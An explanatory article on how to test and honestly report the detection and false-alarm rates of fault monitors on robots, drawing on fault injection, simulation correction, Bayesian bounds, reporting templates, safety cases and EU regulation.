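Comparing two monitors takes far fewer runs than comparing two policies, because both monitors can watch the same run, as long as the recording continues after the first alarm. Each policy needs its own runs because it moves the robot, which changes what happens next. Suppose one monitor catches 70% of faults and another catches 60%, with 15% caught only by the first and 5% only by the second. A paired test then needs about 155 runs for 80% power. Comparing two policies with success rates of 70% and 60% would take 712 runs in total for the same power.

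Every run of a policy yields a success or a failure, but only runs with faults help measure a monitor's detection rate. The normal part of a run provides evidence about false alarms, though this evidence accumulates slowly. If a team runs 59 patrols, each with 25 normal minutes, and gets no false alarms, it has about 25 clean hours. By the Poisson formula, that supports a claim that the false alarm rate is at most one in eight hours. Supporting a claim of at most one in 100 hours would take 300 clean hours, or 720 such patrols, and would still depend on the rate being the same every day.

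Graded scores can also rank monitors in the wrong order. The team could score each alarm by its promptness, from 1 for an immediate alarm down to 0 at the deadline, and N-SCORE would probably distinguish two monitors sooner. But a monitor that catches 90% of faults immediately would average 0.9, while one that catches every fault halfway to the deadline would average 0.5. If any alarm before the deadline prevents the damage, the second monitor is better.

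### Injecting faults

Few teams can wait for 59 brakes to seize naturally. An alternative is fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose in the hardware, the running software or recorded data. The invented team's brake is a convenient hardware example because the team can release it afterwards.

Injecting faults into a real machine is often dangerous, so many researchers do it in simulation. Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, simulated a robot arm that drills and welds near a person's hands. In each run, their software corrupts one joint's position reading, choosing the joint and the error's size, start and duration at random. This randomness is useful for planning a test because each injection is a random draw from a published distribution, so a confidence bound has a definite meaning, though only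 for that distribution.

The researchers ran each task 100 times, half with a constant offset in the reading and half with random noise. Offsets sometimes made the arm speed up and come within 20 centimetres of a hand. Noise never did this, because the software usually couldn't plan a movement until the noise stopped, so the arm paused or skipped a step. A monitor's detection rate over all these faults would therefore mix dangerous faults with ones that only cause delay.

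Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem with simulated drones in *MAVFI*. They tested two detectors, one of them an autoencoder, that made the drone's software repeat a calculation when a value looked abnormal. In each of four environments, they flew 100 normal flights and 900 in which they flipped a single bit in the software once. They flew 300 of those 900 without a detector and 300 with each detector. At about five minutes per flight, each environment took more than 80 hours of flying.

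Most of the injected faults did little harm. On an open farm, where every normal flight succeeded, 97.3% of flights with a fault and no detector also succeeded. With the autoencoder, all 300 flights with a fault succeeded. Hsiao and colleagues describe this as recovering 100% of failures. The result is good, but it rests on a comparison with about eight failed flights. Faults in the software that builds the drone's map of obstacles had almost no effect, because neighbouring parts of the map still showed the obstacle, but faults in planning and control sent the drone on detours or into crashes.

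A team that injects faults must specify which faults count. If it includes harmless ones, it may penalise a monitor for raising no alarm when no action was needed. But counting only harmful faults may mean hundreds of injections to collect 59 of them. The team should set the rule beforehand and base it on what the machine does without the monitor.

The easiest method is to alter existing recordings. The tool from Ma and colleagues can add drift, gaps or a reading stuck at zero. In an afternoon, the invented team could insert a stuck wheel-speed sensor at 1,000 places in its eight runs. But the robot in a recording doesn't react to the altered reading, whereas a robot in operation would, and all 1,000 faults would still share the same eight days of background data.

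### Combining simulated runs with a few real ones

A simulator can provide thousands of faulty runs, but its detection rate may be wrong for the real machine. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, offer a method called SureSim that uses a few real runs to correct many simulated ones. It works as follows:

1. Draw a large set of test conditions at random and simulate a run in each.
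2. Pick n of these conditions at random and make the real run as well.
3. For each of these n pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one.
4. Add the average difference to the average of all the simulated scores.

Suppose the hypothetical team simulates 2,000 cases of a dragging brake, and the monitor catches 96% of them. The team then reproduces 20 of these cases on the real robot. The monitor catches 17 of the 20 on the robot and 19 in simulation, a difference of −10 percentage points, so the corrected detection rate is 86%. If the simulator makes the faults too easy to detect, it inflates the detection rate both in the full set of 2,000 and in the 20 simulated cases used for comparison, so the correction cancels the error on average.

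The price is the uncertainty of the correction. With very many simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is close to

variance of (real − simulated) / n

With n real runs alone, the variance of the estimated mean score would be the variance of the real scores divided by n. Adding simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

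Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. For one control policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72 over 60 paired objects. Adding up to 700 more simulated objects narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method needed over 25% fewer real tests than real testing alone would have needed for the same precision. For another policy, which had a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%.

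The researchers then dropped the hardest of that policy's four starting positions from the analysis. The robot, objects and simulator were the same, but the correlation fell to about −0.05. The robot did well from the remaining positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that were left. The interval still had its guarantee, because the correction comes from real runs, but more than 2,000 extra simulated runs made it no narrower than the one from the 60 real runs alone.

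That result matters for monitors because a good monitor leaves little variation to predict. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of faults both in reality and in simulation. For the correlation to exceed 0.5, the monitor must miss, in simulation, more than half of the faults it misses in reality. A simulator that reproduces the overall miss rate but places the misses on different faults does not help here.

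The guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated conditions come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because they had 120 real objects and took the extra simulated ones from a separate library. They first removed the library objects that had no real counterpart. To make the paired real and simulated scores agree better, they averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions, which required no additional real runs.

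A single real run gives the method one difference between a real and a simulated result. If the monitor caught the fault in both, the difference is zero, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how often simulation and reality would disagree.

### Failure rates too low to test

The rule of 3/(1 − R) becomes impractical for the very low failure rates some machines must meet. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical functions such as flight control.

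*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testing to such levels would take. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years. One failure is too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take longer.

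They considered several ways round this. Faster testing helps if a program rarely receives inputs. A program that handles one input a month could complete its test in 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. Another idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program they examined, the extrapolated rate reached the target after 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

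Butler and Finelli also reject the usual argument for redundancy, that separately written versions of a program fail independently. The same objection applies to a robot with two monitors. If each monitor misses 1% of faults, the pair misses 0.01% only if their misses are independent, and two networks trained on the same runs probably tend to miss the same faults. Testing the 0.01% rate directly would take about 30,000 faults, each detected by at least one monitor.

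Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also examined other kinds of evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining the evidence raises the reliability engineers can demonstrate, but not nearly enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

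Road vehicles have a less extreme target, but showing that they meet it by test driving would still take years. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a change to the software could restart the count.

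One shortcut is to assume a shape for the distribution of scores and extrapolate from it. Levy and Perl's proposed method for certifying neural networks does this with a normal distribution, after testing whether the scores fit one. Such a test can check the shape only within the range of the samples, and a very rare failure lies outside that range.

A monitor usually doesn't have to meet the safety target alone. If a robot has a fault once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses 5% of faults, an undetected fault occurs about once in 20,000 hours. A team can test a 5% miss rate with 59 faults and take the fault rate from maintenance records. This calculation is valid only if the tested faults resemble the ones that occur in service.

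### Conservative Bayesian inference

A prior can include what engineers already know from design reviews, simulations and earlier products, but with few tests the choice of prior can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the team doesn't have to specify a full prior. Before the test, it states only how confident it is that the miss rate is at or below some goal. It then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

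Suppose the team is θ confident that the miss rate is no more than ε, and wants to show that it is no more than a larger value p. After n detections without a miss, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and all the rest just above p, where a poor monitor is hardest to expose. The confidence in the claim is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Take a goal of 1% and a claim of 5%. If the team starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets the goal, 19 detections bring its confidence in the claim to 95%. If it starts out 70% confident, it needs 51, and at 50% it needs 72, more than the 59 of the plan with no prior. (This 95% is a degree of belief, unlike the 95% of a confidence bound.)

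The same formula can reduce the mileage needed to test self-driving cars, but the requirement remains large. Someone who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are ten times safer than human drivers needs about 76 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. Someone who is only 50% confident needs about 300 million.

So the method can shorten a test considerably, but only for a team that already has strong evidence to justify the 90%. The invented team has only one detection so far, which isn't enough, and it can't count that detection again as one of the 19.

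A miss also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. The team said that the miss rate was probably below 1%, which allows it to be exactly zero. A miss rules out zero, and the least favourable prior is then the one that had put all of θ there. To avoid this, the team has to state beforehand the lowest miss rate it considers possible, and justify that number too.

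## Reporting a small evaluation, and judging one

The invented team has only one test run to report until it can make more, and its summary still gives the result as "98% accuracy". A reader can't tell from that figure how many faults the test included, how many days they came from, or whether the team tuned the monitor on the same data.

Such gaps are common. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) observes that papers on robot learning often report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. Other sciences that use machine learning have similar problems. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a reporting checklist agreed by 19 researchers from fields including computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine. The checklist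 is intended for researchers planning a study, referees, and journals that want to enforce standards of transparency and reproducibility.

Krishnamachari sets a minimum of ten items for a defensible evaluation:

1. A hypothesis that the experiment could disprove
2. Strong baselines
3. A defined unit of analysis
4. Several independent trials
5. Effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals
6. Paired comparisons where the design allows them
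7. Several operating conditions
8. Cases where the method does not help
9. A validated simulator or measurement pipeline
10. Enough information for others to reproduce the result

One short test run can't supply items 4 and 7, but the team can at least partly address the other eight. For a baseline, it could run the recording through a simple rule that raises an alarm when the motor current exceeds a limit. If the rule detects the dragging brake sooner and raises no false alarm, the learned monitor added nothing on that patrol.

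### A reporting template

The following template draws on this guidance and on the problems with small tests. The right-hand column is filled in for the invented test.

| Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim and operating conditions | The monitor raises an alarm within one minute when the brake on one wheel drags. The robot follows its usual route through one plant, on a dry floor. |
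| 2. Independent counts, beside the windows | 1 test run, 1 site, 1 robot, 1 fault; 1,800 windows |
| 3. Choice of the test run | The team reserved the eighth run for testing before it trained the monitor, and planned in advance to engage the brake after 25 minutes. |
| 4. Use of the data | Runs 1 to 4 trained the monitor. Runs 5 to 7 set the alarm threshold. Run 8 was only a test. |
| 5. Attempts | The team trained one monitor, scored the test run once and discarded no runs. |
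| 6. Result of each run, with bounds | Run 8: 1 fault detected out of 1, after 30 seconds (95% interval 2.5% to 100%); 1 false alarm in 25 normal minutes (0.06 to 13.4 an hour, if the rate is constant) |
| 7. Missed faults and false alarms | No missed fault. The false alarm lasted three seconds, and the team does not know its cause. |
| 8. Released data | Sensor records and scores for all eight runs, the time at which the brake engaged, and the scoring code |

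The first item must be a definition of success precise enough that two people would score the run the same way. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two of them considered this a failure and the third a success. They recommend that the behaviour's designer write the criteria and someone else score the run, because a second person is more likely to notice ambiguous wording. For a monitor, the criteria should include the deadline and a rule for when two alarms close together count as one.

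Counts matter because a percentage alone doesn't show how much evidence there is. In one comparison, Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that one robot policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts at serving a pancake and another in 11 of 17. Starting from uniform priors, they estimate an 11% chance that the second policy is better. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, that chance would be close to zero.

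The third item should include the date and the conditions, since a change that seems unimportant can ruin a result. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions. After the researchers reorganised their lab, it failed all eight attempts from the same positions. If its success rate were still 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would be about 1 in 4,400. Testing the policy only before or only after the reorganisation would not have revealed the problem. Krishnamachari suggests recording temperature, battery state and network conditions alongside each result.

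Under the fifth item, the team lists aborted runs, excluded runs and repeated scoring. Krishnamachari advises researchers to write exclusion rules before the experiment, never to exclude a run because its result is unfavourable, and to report how many runs they excluded. If the exclusions change the main result, they should report it with and without the excluded runs.

Suppose the invented team had made an earlier test run in which the battery died before anyone engaged the brake. The team could reasonably exclude that run from the detection rate but should still mention it. If the computer running the monitor had crashed during the fault, the team should count the run as a miss, because a crashed monitor in service wouldn't raise an alarm either.

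A description of each error can be more useful than the overall score. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the second in 14. The first usually failed because it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it put the bar in the wrong place or moved away from the tray. Two monitors with equal detection rates could differ just as much, with one missing faint faults and the other missing faults on wet floors.

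Kress-Gazit and colleagues also urge researchers to release evaluation data, which they say is released much less often than training data. Even published files are often hard to use because nobody has explained what each column contains. The invented team should therefore publish its files with a list of sensors, units and time stamps, so that another team can rescore the run with a different deadline.

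### Rewriting "98% accuracy"

With the template filled in, the team can replace its headline with three sentences:

> On one 30-minute patrol of one plant, the monitor raised an alarm 30 seconds after we partly engaged the brake on one wheel, within the one-minute deadline we had set beforehand. It also raised one false alarm during 25 minutes of normal driving. One fault is too few to estimate how often the monitor would catch a dragging brake on other patrols (95% confidence interval: 2.5% to 100%).

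The team can still put the window count in an appendix, as 1,767 of 1,800 windows from one run, without a margin of error.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how much evidence a claim needs. For example, changing "the monitor detected" to "the monitor detects" turns a statement about the past into a prediction about what the monitor will do next time.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
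|---|---|
| "Raised an alarm 30 seconds after the brake began to drag" | The record of one run |
| "Can detect a dragging brake" | One detection that is unlikely to be a coincidence |
| "Detected a dragging brake in n of N runs" | N independent runs, with every miss counted and every exclusion listed |
| "Detects at least R of dragging brakes, with 95% confidence" | An unbroken series of detections in independent runs: 29 for R = 90%, 59 for R = 95%, or a longer plan, fixed in advance, that allows misses |
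| "Raises at most one false alarm in eight hours" | About 24 hours without a false alarm, spread over many days |
| "Detects dragging brakes at new sites" | Faulty runs at several sites that played no part in training or tuning, with sites as the sample size |
| "Catches more faults than monitor B" | Both monitors tested on the same faults, with at least six disagreements if all of them favour the same monitor |
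| "Never misses a dragging brake" | No number of runs is enough |

Of the phrases that a single run supports, "can detect" is the most likely to mislead. It is true of a monitor that catches only one fault in 20, but many readers will take it to mean that the monitor usually works. "Detected the one fault we tested" is about as short and is harder to misread.

### Questions for a reviewer or safety assessor

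An assessor can save time on a small evaluation by asking the questions below in order. Each question is followed by the answer that should lead the assessor to stop reading and reject the claimed detection rate. The run may still be useful as a demonstration.

1. **What does the team claim, and under what conditions?** Stop if the claim is a bare percentage that names no fault, deadline or setting.
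2. **How many independent runs, sites, machines and faults support it?** Stop if the team can give only a number of windows.
3. **Did the test run influence the monitor or the scoring?** Stop if the team trained on any part of the run, or chose the threshold, design or deadline after seeing the result.
4. **How many monitors, thresholds and runs did the team try?** Stop if nobody kept count.
5. **Could a monitor that had learned nothing have passed?** Stop if an untrained copy, a timer or random alarms would score about as well.
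6. **Does the lower confidence bound reach the claimed rate?** Stop if it doesn't.
7. **Which known hazards did the test include?** Stop if the claim covers a serious hazard that the team never tested.

The first four questions need no statistics, and the team should be able to answer them in a few minutes. The fifth may require the raw data. For the seventh, the assessor compares the test with the machine's hazard analysis. Ferreira and colleagues argue that if this analysis shows that a threat is likely in an application, the monitor's test should include that threat, because a monitor may handle one threat well and another badly.

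The questions can be applied to the glider test off Mallorca. Suppose someone cites it as evidence that the monitor detects 90% of lost wings. The claim names a fault, and the researchers trained the monitor on other deployments, which is a good answer to part of the third question. The scores rose sharply for both missing wings. If each rise counts as an alarm and the two removals count as independent, the monitor detected two faults out of two, and the lower bound on its detection rate is 22%. If the removals count as one unit because they were in the same deployment, the bound is 5%. Both bounds are far below 90%, so the claim fails at the sixth question. The assessor would also want to know about the high scores during normal flight.

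### What one run adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. Engineers usually build a safety case by starting with a claim about the whole machine, such as "the robot can patrol this plant without causing a fire", and dividing it into smaller claims that tests, records or analysis can support.

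*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that claims about learned components have to be probabilistic because the components' behaviour is uncertain. In its framework, engineers turn a safety target for the whole system into a numerical requirement for each component.

A single test run adds almost nothing to a numerical claim. Suppose maintenance records show that a brake on the hypothetical robot drags about once in 1,000 hours. After one detection, the 95% confidence bound still allows the monitor to miss up to 95% of such faults. The safety case can therefore support only the claim that an undetected dragging brake will occur at most about once in 1,053 hours, compared with once in 1,000 hours without a monitor. If the robot's safety depends on the monitor's detection rate, one run is not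 enough to approve it.

The test conditions also have to match those in service. Dong and colleagues base their calculations on an operational profile, a description of how often the system will meet each kind of situation. If 30% of the robot's patrols are on wet floors and the team tested only on a dry one, the monitor might miss every fault on wet floors. The lower bound on its detection rate over all patrols is then 70% of the 5% bound from the dry test, or 3.5%.

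One run can provide more evidence for other parts of the safety case, such as the claim that an alarm stops the robot. An honest safety case also includes the team's false alarm, with an estimate of the consequences of a needless stop.

The team could also design the robot so that its safety doesn't depend on the monitor, for example by fitting a thermal switch that cuts power to the motor before it gets hot enough to start a fire. The safety case would then rely on the switch, whose failure rate engineers can estimate from long experience with similar parts. The monitor would often give an earlier warning, but the case wouldn't need a figure for its detection rate. The team would still have to show that a fault in the monitor can't disable the switch, which it can do by analysing the design.

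Engineers interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reported that companies often rely on monitors without machine learning to keep a learned system safe, because safety standards mostly didn't suit the development of learned models. The engineers thought it unwise to rely only on these monitors, and one said that safety should come from the model and the monitor together.

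### What standards and law require

The main standard for safety cases of this kind is UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, states that it requires a safety argument but doesn't define pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. The standard covers the validation of machine-learning functions, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but because it has no pass mark, a team can't use it to determine how many faults a monitor has to detect.

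This was deliberate. When the first edition appeared in 2020, Phil Koopman of Edge Case Research explained in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product." The latest edition listed in GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, is from March 2023. According to its text, the standard's requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

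Developers don't have to publish the safety case. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that an assessment report states how far a developer has met the standard's requirements, but not what the safety case contains. A buyer who sees only the report has to ask whether a monitor was tested on one fault or 59.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The provider must declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets no minimum accuracy or number of test runs in the text it reproduces. The article instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

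Under the Act's preamble, providers should communicate performance figures "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). A recital guides interpretation and doesn't create a duty by itself, but a provider that declared "98% accuracy" based on one run would have trouble meeting this standard. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, notes that Article 9 requires testing against metrics defined beforehand. The newsletter also advises providers to declare only metrics they can remeasure on a schedule, since the authorities can check a system against its declared figure.

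Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, none of the following rules applies yet.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15, for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
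| 2 August 2028 | Article 15, for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I |
| By 2 August 2028 | Corresponding AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

An inspection robot would probably count as machinery. The 2026 regulation removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission must also take those rules into account when it writes measures on AI safety components in civil aviation.

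The European Union's Machinery Regulation also affects who judges the evidence. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". It is debatable whether this covers a monitor that stops learning before installation. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, although the law's essential safety requirements still apply. Assessors therefore have no such standard for how many test runs to demand.

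Because the law sets no minimum number of runs, the provider has to justify the number it used, even if it used only one. The assessor has to judge whether that justification is good enough, given the consequences of a missed fault or a false alarm.

### The case for publishing single-run demonstrations

Krishnamachari recommends at least ten runs for each configuration and calls a result from a single operating condition "an anecdote". A journal that applied this rule strictly would reject most tests on gliders, lunar robots and other machines that are expensive to run. Much of what those tests reveal would be known only to the teams that ran them.

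Some of that information is useful even without a detection rate. For example, after reading about the Mallorca test, another glider team can record training flights at every pitch setting it plans to use, even if it doesn't know how often an unfamiliar setting causes high scores.

Teams can also combine results from single runs. If ten teams each test the same monitor once at a different site, their combined results are better evidence of how it performs at new sites than ten runs at one site would be. This works only if the teams use the same definition of a timely alarm and report the same details, which is a good reason to use a common template. If the teams test different monitors, the combined results describe the general approach and can't establish the reliability of any one product.

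The main danger is that teams will publish only their successes. Suppose ten teams each test a monitor with a true detection rate of 50% on one fault. On average, five monitors detect it. If only those five teams publish, a reader sees five detections in five runs and calculates a lower bound of 55%, which is above the true rate. The reader can't correct for this without knowing how many other teams ran the test.

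To prevent selective reporting, the team has to announce the test before the run, with its date, fault and deadline, and commit to publishing the result whether or not the monitor succeeds. Labeling the result a "single run" is not enough. A funder or test site could help by keeping a public list of planned tests, so that readers could see which ones never produced a report.

When a team has announced a demonstration in this way, the label should give the counts: "Single-run demonstration: one robot, one site, one fault." The label should appear in the abstract and in the caption of every figure that shows the result, because many people look at figures without reading the text. The paper should not give a detection percentage without its count and interval, or show error bars calculated from windows.

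Even a careful label can get lost when someone quotes the result in a press release or a sales brochure, so it is safer to put the count in the result itself. Anyone who copies "detected one fault out of one" also copies the sample size, which "100% detection" leaves out.
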